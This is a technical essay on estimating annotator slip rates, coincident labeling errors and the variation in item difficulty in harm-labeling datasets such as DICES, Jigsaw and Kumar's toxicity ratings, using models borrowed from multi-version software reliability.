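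Slips are the easiest to measure, because a developer can ask the same person the same question twice. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labeled the item many times without remembering their earlier answers. If an annotator gives the other label with probability f, two answers from the same person will differ with probability 2f(1−f). Setting this equal to the observed share of repeated answers that differ and solving for f gives the slip rate.

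Few annotators answer the same question often enough to estimate a slip rate for each item. Gordon and colleagues therefore grouped items on which annotators were similarly divided and assumed that items in a group had similar slip rates. They used a public collection of comments labeled for toxicity by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which contains 100,696 repeat labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%. The average across the collection was 12.2%.

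The next step is to remove the slips from the observed votes. If a share p of the votes are "toxic" and the slip rate is f, the share of primary labels that are "toxic" is (p − f) / (1 − 2f). For example, if six in ten annotators call a comment toxic and the slip rate is 17.6%, the corrected split is about 65 to 35. Two annotators would disagree about this comment 48% of the time before the correction and 45% after it. Although this slip rate is high, nearly all the disagreement would remain if annotators never slipped.

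Gordon and colleagues developed the method to show how classifiers would perform against individual people's labels. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's label would catch only 49% of the "toxic" primary labels. The other 51% belong to people who were outvoted, and their labels are treated as errors when the majority label is the reference. A real toxicity classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

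Gordon and colleagues tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labeled the same comment at least three times, treating that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The estimated slip rate was 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. The correction moved the measured accuracy 27% of the way toward the value based on the primary labels. They also acknowledge that a changed answer may not be an accident, since someone torn between two labels might accept either.

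An annotator who has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when asked a second time, and the repeated answer will look like a firm opinion. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes annotator policy models, which can find such consistent mistakes. A language model first labels the features of each conversation, such as the user asking for advice or the bot changing the subject. An algorithm then searches for a short list of feature combinations that predicts when a particular annotator will say "unsafe". Comparing that list with one fitted to the expert labels shows where the annotator applies a different rule.

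As a test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules the method learned from their labels reflected the difference. On two safety datasets, the short rule lists reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels from five language models. The lists are useful summaries of how an annotator labels, but they leave much unexplained.

In the 350 DICES conversations, the method showed that some annotators had marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the bot's response. Other annotators objected when the bot deflected a harmful remark without challenging it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled the examples safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case.

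The researchers also fitted rules to the majority labels of different demographic groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the bot replied kindly about the wonders of nature before asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials tended to consider this change of subject unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The researchers treat such contrasts as signs of differing values but don't claim that age or any other group membership causes them.

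These causes of disagreement affect shared errors differently. Slips spread evenly over the items act like random clicking and add little to Var(θ). In the Jigsaw data, though, people were less consistent on contested comments, so slips made some items harder than others. Errors from judging the wrong part of a conversation are more concentrated. If a fifth of annotators make this mistake, every conversation with a harmful user and an acceptable reply has a difficulty of at least about 0.2, and clearer instructions could make all of these conversations less difficult at once. When the policy doesn't cover a case, a developer has to decide what it should require before anyone can count errors. Annotators' values may still differ after that decision, but people can often apply a rule they disagree with.

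The categories overlap. Filling an apparent gap in the wording, such as whether a deflection is good enough, requires deciding how firmly a chatbot should challenge its users. In all three examples of misread or unclear rules, annotators flagged responses that the experts passed. But when the crowd's majority and the expert conflicted in DICES, the crowd was more lenient more than seven times as often as the expert was, so those examples don't explain most of the conflict.

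### When no label is correct

A deeper objection is that if reasonable people disagree about whether a deflection is safe, and no fact would settle the matter, then calling either side mistaken is meaningless, and so is θ. Chew and colleagues allow for either a shared truth or individual ones, and offer a statistical test of which fits a given task better. However, they tried it on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and harm labels may behave differently.

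The model needs a fixed reference label, but that label doesn't have to be true. θ(x) can be read as the probability that an annotator departs from a chosen standard on item x, and a coincident error as a departure that two annotators share. The formulas stay the same, but the conclusion a developer may draw from them changes, since fewer departures make the labels more faithful to the standard but not necessarily better. The "flawless adjudicator" of the earlier examples becomes someone who applies the standard perfectly.

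A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, so it can't avoid choosing a standard. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, point out that using a majority vote makes this choice implicitly. They built a toxicity classifier that lets its operator decide whose views count by choosing the makeup of a jury. Eighteen moderators of online communities tried it, and the juries they chose changed the classifier's decision on 14% of items.

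Reversing an item's reference label, which turns θ into 1 − θ, changes the rate of shared errors more when annotators are less divided. If they are evenly split, two of them are both wrong 25% of the time under either label. With a 60–40 split, the figure is 16% under one label and 36% under the other. If they are unanimous, it is zero under one and 100% under the other. The objection that there is no correct answer is most persuasive for evenly split items, where the choice of reference label makes the least difference to the count of shared errors.

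The choice of reference label matters most when annotators agree with one another but an outside standard contradicts them, as with the 1,768 images that only their submitters called unsafe. A developer unsure which of two standards to use can estimate the mean error rate under both. The disagreement rate is the same under either standard, so any difference between the two mean error rates equals the difference in the rate of shared errors.

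## Estimating the variation from a few labels per item

Once a developer has chosen a reference label for each item, every annotator's label is either right or wrong. If k of an item's n labels are wrong, k/n is a natural estimate of the item's difficulty, θ, and is correct on average even when n is small. But the Eckhardt–Lee model needs the average of θ², and squaring k/n overestimates θ² on average. With only three or five labels per item, the excess can be larger than the quantity the developer is trying to measure.

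### Counting pairs of wrong labels

Suppose every item in a batch has a difficulty of exactly 0.1, and three annotators label each one. Since difficulty doesn't vary, any given pair of annotators should both be wrong on 1% of the items. The number of wrong labels per item still varies by chance: nobody is wrong on 72.9% of the items, one annotator is wrong on 24.3%, two on 2.7% and all three on 0.1%. A developer who treats each item's fraction of wrong labels as its difficulty gets values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The average of their squares across the batch is 0.04, so the estimated rate of coincident errors is four times too high. Subtracting μ², which is 0.01, gives an apparent variance of 0.03, although the true variance is zero.

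In general, the average of (k/n)² exceeds θ² by θ(1−θ)/n. The excess arises because squaring k/n amounts to drawing two of the item's labels at random while allowing the same label to come up twice. A wrong label always coincides with itself, which says nothing about whether two people make the same mistake. The remedy is to count only pairs of different annotators. The share of those pairs in which both are wrong is

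estimate of θ² = k(k−1) / (n(n−1))

and this is correct on average for any n of at least two. In the example, an item with two wrong labels scores 1/3, an item with three scores 1, and all others score 0. The average is 0.027 × 1/3 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.01, as it should be.

The estimate for a single item is crude. With five labels, it can only be 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. Averaging over many items gives an estimate of the rate of coincident errors, and subtracting the square of the mean error rate gives an estimate of Var(θ). If difficulty hardly varies, the result may be slightly negative, which means the variance is too small to detect in that sample.

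Items can have different numbers of labels, provided that the decision to collect extra labels didn't depend on the first ones. Many labeling projects break this condition by having a third person label only the items on which two annotators disagree. If that person is also wrong, the item now has a pair of matching errors, but an item that both annotators got right never gets a third label that might be wrong. Applying the formula to all the labels would then overstate coincident errors. The developer can avoid this by using only the two labels that every item received.

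Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, derived an estimator of this kind for majority-voting systems. It uses the number of programs that failed on each test to average the failure rate over every subset of the programs of a chosen size. They showed that no other unbiased estimator based on those counts has a smaller variance. The same averaging gives the formula above when applied to pairs that fail only when both members fail.

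They tried their method on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. On the same data, counting pairs gives a joint failure rate of 0.0013%, the figure quoted earlier, while squaring the proportions without the correction gives 0.0038%, almost three times as much. Even with 27 programs, failures were so rare that chance dominates the uncorrected figure. More than half of it comes from 15,138 tests on which only one program failed, and which therefore contain no coincident failures. The rarer the errors, the more labels per item a developer needs before the bias becomes negligible.

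Lee and Eckhardt estimated that an average three-program system would fail on about 0.0037% of tests, with a standard error of about 4% of that figure. The standard error covers only the random selection of tests, and they warned that it doesn't apply to predictions about a new group of programmers. Similarly, a dozen people who label 50,000 comments give a precise estimate of how often those dozen err together, but a much less precise one for a different dozen. Repeating the calculation with one annotator left out at a time would show how far the result depends on a few people. Item response models, which estimate each annotator's severity along with each item's difficulty, can also help when the same people label many items.

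The calculation of precision also assumes that the counts on successive tests are independent. Lee and Eckhardt couldn't check this because Knight and Leveson had published only totals. The assumption would be doubtful for comments from the same thread, or if annotators working through one batch tend to make errors together. A thousand comments from fifty threads contain less information about difficulty than a thousand unrelated ones.

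### When the annotators supply their own reference

So far, the reference label has come from outside the group of annotators. Many developers have no such labels and use the majority vote of the same annotators whose errors they want to count. This makes the errors look rarer than they are, even when most annotators in the population would label the item correctly.

Suppose three annotators label an item with a difficulty of 0.3. When one of them is wrong, the majority is right and the developer counts one error in three. When two are wrong, the majority is wrong, so the developer counts the one correct label as the error. When all three are wrong, the developer counts no errors. One or two annotators are wrong 63% of the time, so the apparent error rate is 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.21 instead of 0.30.

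The result is worse for coincident errors. At most one of three annotators can be in the minority, so the developer never finds two who are both wrong and estimates a rate of zero, whatever the true rate is. With five annotators, the estimate for this item rises to 4.4%, less than half the true rate of 9%.

The distortion arises because each annotator helps choose the label that decides whether that annotator was wrong. A developer can remove it by using separate labels for the reference, either from experts or from annotators whose own errors aren't counted. For example, in the part of DICES with 123 ratings per conversation, a developer could use 50 of each conversation's ratings to determine the reference and count errors among the other 73.

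The majority label from a small reference panel is sometimes wrong. If three other people from the same population supply the reference for the item with a difficulty of 0.3, their majority label is wrong 21.6% of the time. When it is wrong, the developer counts every correct annotator as wrong. The estimated rate of coincident errors becomes 17.6%, nearly twice the true rate. With fifteen people on the panel, the estimate falls to 11%.

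Someone with only five labels per item can make both calculations. One uses the majority of all five as the reference. The other uses the majority of three as the reference, counts errors in the remaining two, and averages over the ten ways of dividing the labels. As long as most of the population would label an item correctly, the estimate from all five is too low on average and the estimate from the divided labels is too high, so the true value lies between them. In this example the estimates are 4.4% and 17.6%. This wide range shows how little five labels can establish without an outside reference. Neither method helps with items that most of the population would label incorrectly.

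### The beta-binomial model

Counting pairs gives the variance of difficulty but not the shape of its distribution. A developer may also want to know how many items are very hard, or how often the majority of a larger team would be wrong. A common approach is to assume that difficulty follows a particular kind of distribution and fit it to the counts.

Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta-binomial distribution for this purpose. In this model, each input's difficulty is drawn at random from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The number of programs that fail on that input then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in several tosses of a biased coin. Nicola and Goyal also developed a method that predicts the reliability of a multi-program system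 from either measured failure counts or an assumed distribution such as the beta-binomial. With this method, they found that having programs compare intermediate results to correct wrong ones was effective only when failures were lightly correlated. Littlewood and colleagues cite this work as showing how to estimate the variance of difficulty from a large sample of finished programs.

Two numbers determine the beta curve. One is the mean, μ. The other can be written as ρ, the correlation between two annotators' errors, which is 0 if all items are equally hard and 1 if each item is either always right or always wrong. They give the variance directly:

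Var(θ) = μ(1−μ)ρ

If μ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Adding μ² gives a coincident error rate of 2.8%, compared with 1% if errors were independent. When one annotator mislabels an item, a second annotator also mislabels it 28% of the time.

This relation between ρ and the variance holds for any distribution of difficulty, so a developer who wants only the coincident error rate of two annotators doesn't need the beta curve. The curve matters for groups of three or more annotators, where it can give wrong estimates. The table shows three distributions, each with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. The last column gives the error rate of a majority vote among a very large number of annotators.

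| Difficulty of the items | Exactly one of two annotators wrong | Both of two wrong | All of three wrong | Majority of a very large team wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% at 0.28, the rest at 0 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Beta curve | 14.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 2.2% at 1, the rest at 0.08 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With two labels per item, the three distributions produce identical data, however many items are labelled. But a large team would make no mistakes under the distribution in the top row, while under the one in the bottom row all its members would mislabel the same 2.2% of items. Three labels per item can distinguish the distributions if there are many items, because the share of items that all three annotators get wrong differs. In general, n labels per item give the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, and anything else about the distribution comes from the assumed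 curve.

The hardest items matter because, when more than half the population would mislabel an item, a majority vote by a larger team is more likely to get it wrong than a vote by a smaller one. In one of the distributions that Eckhardt and Lee invented, inputs on which most programs would fail kept a voting system's failure rate from ever dropping below five in a million, however many programs voted. In another, reliability peaked at seven programs and fell when more were added.

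Knight and Leveson's counts show how badly a beta curve can fit real failures. The right-hand column below comes from a beta-binomial distribution with the same mean and variance of difficulty as their data.

| Programs that failed on a test | Tests observed | Tests expected from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 983,607 | 984,625 |
| 1 | 15,138 | 12,643 |
| 2 | 551 | 2,133 |
| 3 | 343 | 459 |
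| 4 | 242 | 107 |
| 5 or more | 119 | 34 |

By construction, the curve gives exactly the right failure rate for a random pair of programs. But it predicts nearly four times too many tests on which exactly two programs fail, and less than a third of the tests on which five or more do. An engineer relying on it would have underestimated how often a group of programs fails together on one of the hardest inputs. Fitting the curve differently would change the numbers somewhat, but two parameters can't match every row.

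Eckhardt and Lee had already raised a similar objection to an earlier software model with a "correlation" factor. They questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could capture something that probably varies from input to input. Later researchers tried other ways of describing the variation. *Modeling Correlation in Software Recovery Blocks* (Tomek, 1993) compared the beta-binomial with an alternative method and with the assumption of independence.

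*Performability Modeling of N Version Programming Technique* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Grnarov, 1995) divides the inputs into types on which programs behave similarly, instead of choosing a curve. It then combines each type's failure rate with how often the type occurs. For harm labels, the types might include plain insults, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs. A developer can see which types of items cause the coincident errors, and can recalculate if the item mix changes. However, the method ignores variation in difficulty within each type. If half the sarcastic comments have a difficulty of 0.1 and half 0.5, giving them all the average of 0.3 lowers their estimated rate of coincident errors from 13% to 9%.

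Even a good fit wouldn't show that the Eckhardt–Lee explanation is right. Kim and Shin, in *Modeling of Externally-Induced/Common-Cause Faults in Fault-Tolerant Systems*, used the beta-binomial for computer modules that share an environment, such as one with electromagnetic interference. They had little real data, so they wrote a simulation in which each faulty module directly raised the probability that the next would be faulty. When this effect was strongest, the simulated system had no faulty modules in 99.138% of cases. The fitted beta-binomial gave 99.141%, and a binomial, which assumes independence, gave 98.948%.

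In that simulation, faults spread from module to module, which the Eckhardt–Lee model does not allow, but the beta-binomial still fits. If annotators can see each other's answers and copy mistakes, their errors may therefore follow a beta-binomial distribution very closely, and a developer could easily mistake the copying for variation in difficulty. The developer can rule out copying only by checking how the labels were collected.

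### Kappa and alpha measure a different variance

Dataset papers often report kappa or alpha, and it is tempting to use one of these as an estimate of ρ. Their formulas look almost the same. With two labels and many items, both statistics are approximately

Var(p) / (π(1−π))

where p(x) is the harm share of an item and π is its average over all items. The formula for ρ is Var(θ) / (μ(1−μ)). It has the same form, but it uses the probability of a wrong label instead of the probability of a "harmful" label.

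This difference matters because the harm share varies widely when harmful and harmless items are easy to tell apart. For example, a batch might be half plain threats that 95% of annotators call harmful and half greetings that 5% call harmful. Every item has a difficulty of 0.05, so difficulty doesn't vary and errors are independent. Kappa is still 0.81, because the harm share is 0.95 for the threats and 0.05 for the greetings.

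A batch with a higher kappa can even have more coincident errors. Suppose two batches are each half harmful and half harmless, and annotators mislabel 10% of the items in each. In the first, every item has a difficulty of 0.1, so kappa is 0.64 and two annotators are both wrong on 1% of the items. In the second, 80% of the items have a difficulty of 0 and 20% have a difficulty of 0.5, so kappa is 0.80 but two annotators are both wrong on 5% of the items.

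Chew and colleagues' measurement model explains why. In it, every label of an item includes the item's true value and the same error due to the item's difficulty. Without a reference label, comparing annotators' answers can't separate the two. In classical test theory, from which the model comes, a test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in what the test measures. Agreement statistics for labels, including cross-replication reliability, are used similarly. They help determine whether annotators can distinguish harmful from harmless items, but they count a mistake that every annotator makes as part of the truth.

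The problem disappears if every item in a batch has the same reference label. When all the items are harmful, for instance, θ(x) is 1 − p(x), so the two variances are equal and kappa estimates ρ. For a mixed batch with reference labels, the developer can estimate ρ by marking each annotator's label "right" or "wrong" against the reference label and computing alpha on those marks. Most statistical packages can compute alpha.

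### How many labels per item

Most research on the number of ratings per item is about how many are needed to compare AI models. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings of each, so that a test would reliably detect that one model matches human ratings better than another. For many common measures of performance, five to ten ratings per item weren't enough. The comparison could become more reliable with as many as 100 ratings per item, even though this left far fewer items.

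Nobody had a dataset large enough to test this directly, so they used simulation. They fitted curves to seven real datasets, including Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings and a set of 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and COVID-19, each rated for offensiveness by five people. From these curves they generated artificial human ratings and the outputs of two hypothetical models. One model's outputs had the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's differed slightly. They then varied the numbers of items and ratings and counted how often a statistical test detected the difference.

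The simulation depends on some guesses. None of the datasets had enough ratings per item to show how opinions about a single item are distributed, so Homan and colleagues assumed a variant of the normal curve. They chose the other curves by comparing histograms by eye. They also cite a 2014 study by Lin and others that reached the opposite conclusion for training data, that labeling more items once each is more useful than labeling fewer items repeatedly.

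Estimating coincident errors needs fewer labels per item. In the earlier hypothetical batch of easy, doubtful and misleading items, two random annotators both mislabel 2.04% of items. Suppose a developer who doesn't know this rate draws 1,000 items at random from a large supply with the same mix, obtains a perfect reference label for each, and counts the pairs of labels in which both are wrong. With two labels per item, the standard error of the estimate is 0.45 percentage points. With five it is 0.34. With an unlimited number it would still be 0.29, because the sample may contain a larger or smaller share of the rare misleading items than the supply does, and only drawing more items can reduce that source of error.

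The best division of the budget depends mainly on what a reference label costs. If reference labels are free, 5,000 ordinary labels are better spent on 2,500 items with two labels each (a standard error of 0.28 points) than on 1,000 items with five. But a reference label from an expert may cost as much as ten ordinary labels. On a budget equivalent to 15,000 ordinary labels, the developer could afford 1,250 items with two labels each (a standard error of 0.40 points), 1,000 with five (0.34) or 750 with ten (0.36), so five labels per item would be about right. These figures would change somewhat for a batch with a different mix of difficulty.

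Identifying which items are hard takes many more labels than estimating an average over all items. For an item with a difficulty of 0.25, the standard error of k/n is 0.19 with five labels, so the developer can hardly distinguish it from an item that every annotator labels correctly or one that half of annotators label incorrectly. With 72 labels, as in DICES, the standard error is 0.05.

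## How much difficulty varies in measured harm data

Published harm datasets tend to have either many items or many labels per item, and Homan and colleagues complain that very few public ones have plenty of both. The largest contain tens of thousands of comments with four or five labels each. A few have about 100 labels per item but only a few hundred items. Nobody collected these labels to measure coincident errors, so estimates of those errors have to come from the published agreement figures.

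### Toxic and offensive comments

In Kumar and colleagues' 2021 collection, five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of the comments, and 28% of those were unanimous. Since 28% of 53% is also about 15%, nearly all the unanimous comments must be ones that every rater called "not at all toxic".

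A five-step scale exaggerates disagreement, because two raters who choose "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" may have almost the same opinion. The variance of a comment's ratings, with the steps numbered from 0 to 4, better measures how far apart the raters were. The median variance was 0.8 for all comments and 1.3 for those with a median rating of "slightly toxic" or worse. For 7.5% of comments, the variance was 3.0 or more, which with five raters requires at least one rating of "not at all toxic" and one of "extremely toxic".

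Kumar and colleagues say these comments show widespread disagreement, but some may just have had one unusual rater. Their example, a sarcastic reply about free college, loan forgiveness and slavery, has a variance of 3.2. Four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "extremely toxic" would give the same variance. With yes-or-no labels, those ratings would be a four-to-one vote, which doesn't suggest an especially hard item.

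The word "toxic" probably adds to the disagreement. In a pilot survey, Kumar and colleagues asked 300 people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". "Toxic" covered the widest range of problems, from insults and threats to off-topic or unconstructive comments. That range suited a broad survey, but it also made it easier for raters to disagree about what counts as toxic.

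Jigsaw, the Google unit whose data Gordon and colleagues used to estimate slip rates, released labeled comments for machine-learning challenges in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news websites. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement on D3, a dataset that adds many more ratings to 4,554 comments from the Jigsaw collections. At least 24 people rated each comment from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive), and a rating of 3 or more counted as "offensive".

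Krippendorff's alpha for D3 was about 0.11. When labels are yes-or-no and there are many items, alpha is roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between items. Differences between comments therefore explain only about a ninth of the variation in D3. The rest comes from differences between people rating the same comment, including mistakes. The raters lived in eight world regions, which may have lowered agreement, but alpha was only 0.14 among the North Americans.

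The disagreement rate depends on both alpha and how common each label is. With an alpha of 0.11, two raters would disagree on 16% of comments if one in ten D3 ratings were "offensive", and on 45% if half were.

### Rasch models of hate speech

A different approach gives each comment a position on a scale and estimates how strict each annotator is. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues did this for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each of their 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about 26 comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for violence or genocide. The resulting scale runs from support for a group, through neutral remarks, to calls for its extermination.

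To combine the answers, Kennedy and colleagues used a Rasch model, a type of item response model from educational testing. It predicts the odds that an annotator will choose one answer instead of the next one down, such as "strongly agree" instead of "agree":

log(odds) = comment's score − question's difficulty − annotator's severity − threshold for that answer

Here, a question's "difficulty" is how hateful a comment must be before annotators answer yes, which differs from θ in the Eckhardt–Lee model. The question about genocide, for example, has a high difficulty. "Severity" can also mislead, since a severe annotator needs stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. The model can only distinguish severe annotators from those who happened to get mild comments if assignments overlap. Kennedy and colleagues spread every group of comments over several batches, and each annotator also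 labeled six comments from a common reference set.

A Rasch model implies that difficulty, θ, varies between comments. For a single yes-or-no question, each comment's score can be measured from the point where a typical annotator is equally likely to answer yes or no. If the reference label is the answer this annotator is more likely to give, difficulty is the chance that the annotator gives the other answer. A comment at zero has a difficulty of 50%. At two units above zero, the typical annotator says yes 88% of the time, so the difficulty is 12%, and at four units it is 2%. Difficulty would be constant only if every comment were equally far from zero.

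Annotators' standards matter most near that line. An annotator one unit more severe than average has a 27% chance of mislabeling the comment at two units, while an annotator one unit less severe than average has a 5% chance. Kennedy and colleagues think annotators with different severities should give different answers, as long as each applies the same standard from one comment to the next.

The comment scores have a reported reliability of 94%, meaning that 94% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between comments. This is compatible with an alpha of 0.11 because alpha compares single answers, whereas each score combines ten answers from each of several annotators and corrects for their severity. The 94% may be somewhat too high, because the model assumes that an annotator's ten answers about a comment are independent given the comment's score and the annotator's severity.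 Someone who misreads a comment will probably get several of the questions wrong together.

Like agreement statistics, the scores can't reveal mistakes that most annotators share. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that several raters can agree on a biased assessment.

The reference set comes closest in this collection to measuring difficulty directly. It consists of 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*). With 200 labels, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at most 3.5 percentage points. But the reference comments were chosen to cover six levels of the scale, so their average difficulty would be a poor guide to that of a typical comment.

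Sachdeva and Boudol also merged some answer options before fitting their model to the human labels, reducing five answers to two for the questions on violence, genocide and dehumanization. For genocide, the intermediate answers had not worked as an ordered scale for human annotators. Some disagreement on finely graded questions is therefore about what the grades mean and would disappear if annotators answered only yes or no.

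### An estimate for DICES

DICES has enough published detail for a rough estimate of coincident errors. Only its smaller part, the 350 conversations called DICES-350, has expert safety labels. *DICES Dataset* excludes 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which leaves 104 ratings per conversation.

These raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about possible problems, such as violent content, bias and misinformation. The researchers then derived each rater's overall verdict on the conversation, which was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was an "unsure" but no "yes", and "safe" otherwise. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

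Under this rule, an annotator with a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, independently, would wrongly call 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Some of the disagreement in DICES-350 may come from this rule.

Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated alpha within several groups of these raters. It ranged from about 0.15 to 0.22 across ethnic groups, and the equivalent figure for pairs of one man and one woman was 0.175. A value of 0.17 is therefore reasonable for the whole pool. If "unsure" counts as "safe", there are two safe verdicts for every unsafe one. Two people who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would disagree 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44.4% of the time. An alpha of 0.17 means that the actual disagreement rate is 17% lower than that:

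D = 0.83 × 44.4% = 36.9%

This is approximate because Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated alpha with "unsure" as a separate answer. Counting "unsure" as "unsafe" would raise D to about 40%.

On average, one third of raters call a conversation unsafe, and the same figures imply that this share has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across conversations. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the share is between 14% and 53% for about two thirds of conversations, and raters are close to unanimous on only a few.

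With D at 36.9%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 24% against any reference label, provided that raters are right more often than wrong. The reference label determines how far the true error rate exceeds that minimum.

One option is to treat the raters' most common verdict as correct. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that about 70% of raters choose it for a typical conversation, so the mean error rate is about 30%. Subtracting the 18.4% of conversations on which only the first of two randomly drawn raters is wrong leaves 11.6% on which both are wrong, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

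The expert labels imply a higher rate, because they contradict the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. If the crowd splits 70–30 both on those conversations and on the others, the mean error rate is 0.66 × 30% + 0.34 × 70% = 44%, and two raters are both wrong on 25% of conversations.

| Reference label | Mean error rate | Both raters wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
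| Any, at the minimum error rate | 24% | 6% | 6% |
| The crowd's most popular verdict | 30% | 11.6% | 9% |
| The expert's label | 44% | 25% | 19% |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed split. If the crowd divided 60–40 on the conversations where the expert contradicted it, and more decisively on the rest, the mean error rate would be 37% and both raters would be wrong on 18%.

In the second and third rows, coincident errors are only about 1.3 times as common as they would be if raters erred independently. Difficulty varies, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points in the second row and 25 in the third. But individual raters are wrong so often that many errors would coincide even if they were independent, so uneven difficulty adds proportionally few.

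### Which content divides annotators

Disagreement seems to be greatest for content of intermediate harmfulness. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, built a dataset to study this range. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely harmless (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). They selected 150 of the 62,612 results, and 100 people rated each of the 150 from 0 to 100. The instructions anchored the scale with a question about the weather in Seattle as a 0 and a request for help trafficking children as a 100.

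The raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. A researcher or somebody at risk might need that information. The most contested range is closer to the harmful end of the scale than to the harmless end, as in Kumar and colleagues' pilot study, where agreement was lowest for comments with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The prompts' levels are only a rough guide, though, because their correlation with the human ratings was 0.59.

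When raters score prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, the disagreement rate depends on the cut-off chosen. Suppose the ratings of a prompt are spread evenly between 30 and 70. Under a policy that bans everything above 50, the raters are evenly divided about whether to allow the prompt, but under one that bans only what is above 80, they all agree to allow it. A stricter or looser policy can therefore change which items are hard, even if the ratings stay the same.

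The evidence that difficulty varies by type of harm is weaker. Li and colleagues found that prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings than prompts involving psychological or social harm. This shows which harms people consider worse, but not which they disagree about more, since people can agree as closely about a mild harm as about a serious one.

Comparing types of harm requires assigning each item to a type, and annotators disagree about that too. In Kumar and colleagues' study, raters who found a comment toxic also marked it as an insult, profanity, a threat, an identity attack or sexual harassment, choosing as many categories as they liked. When all five raters considered a comment toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time. Exact matching is a demanding test with so many possible combinations, but chance-corrected agreement was also low, with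 a median kappa of 0.10 across groups of five raters. If two of five raters see a threat in a comment, their disagreement with the other three about its toxicity may be about whether it is a threat.

Experts can sort the items by topic instead, as they did for DICES-350. They classed 22% of the conversations as racial, 14% as political, 10% as gendered, and 7% each as misinformation and medical. But 7% of 350 is about 25 conversations, which is too few to compare disagreement between topics with much confidence.

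Bias is the strongest candidate for the most divisive type of harm, because it is where Rastogi and colleagues' policy raters missed the most images that the diverse raters found harmful. But this compares the two groups and doesn't show how much raters within either group disagreed.

### A comparison outside harm

Annotators also disagree about much less sensitive questions. In natural language inference, they read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples from existing datasets. For about a third of the examples, annotators instead chose the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

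Careless work can't explain much of the disagreement. Applicants for the main task had to pass an entry test, which 40% failed. After that, about one question in ten was a hidden check that more than 95% of earlier annotators had answered the same way. The researchers blocked people who missed too many of these checks. The annotators who stayed still got about 8% of the checks wrong, so a small error rate seems to remain even on very easy items.

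For the story task, Nie and colleagues used every example in a standard test set, whether or not it seemed contested. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. The distribution was roughly U-shaped, with near-total agreement on many examples, deep division on many others, and fewer in between. Harm labels might show the same pattern in ordinary traffic, but we can't tell from the harm datasets described here, because their creators did not choose items at random.

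*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) collected labels from five annotators for each of 225 inference examples. All five agreed on 105 examples, and four of five agreed on another 68. Two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 27% of the time, compared with about 37% in DICES-350. If each annotator had the same 16% chance of giving an unusual answer on every example, the disagreement rate would also be 27%, but the annotators would be unanimous on 42% of the examples and split four to one on 40%. The actual figures were 47% and 30%, so difficulty varied between examples, but only moderately.

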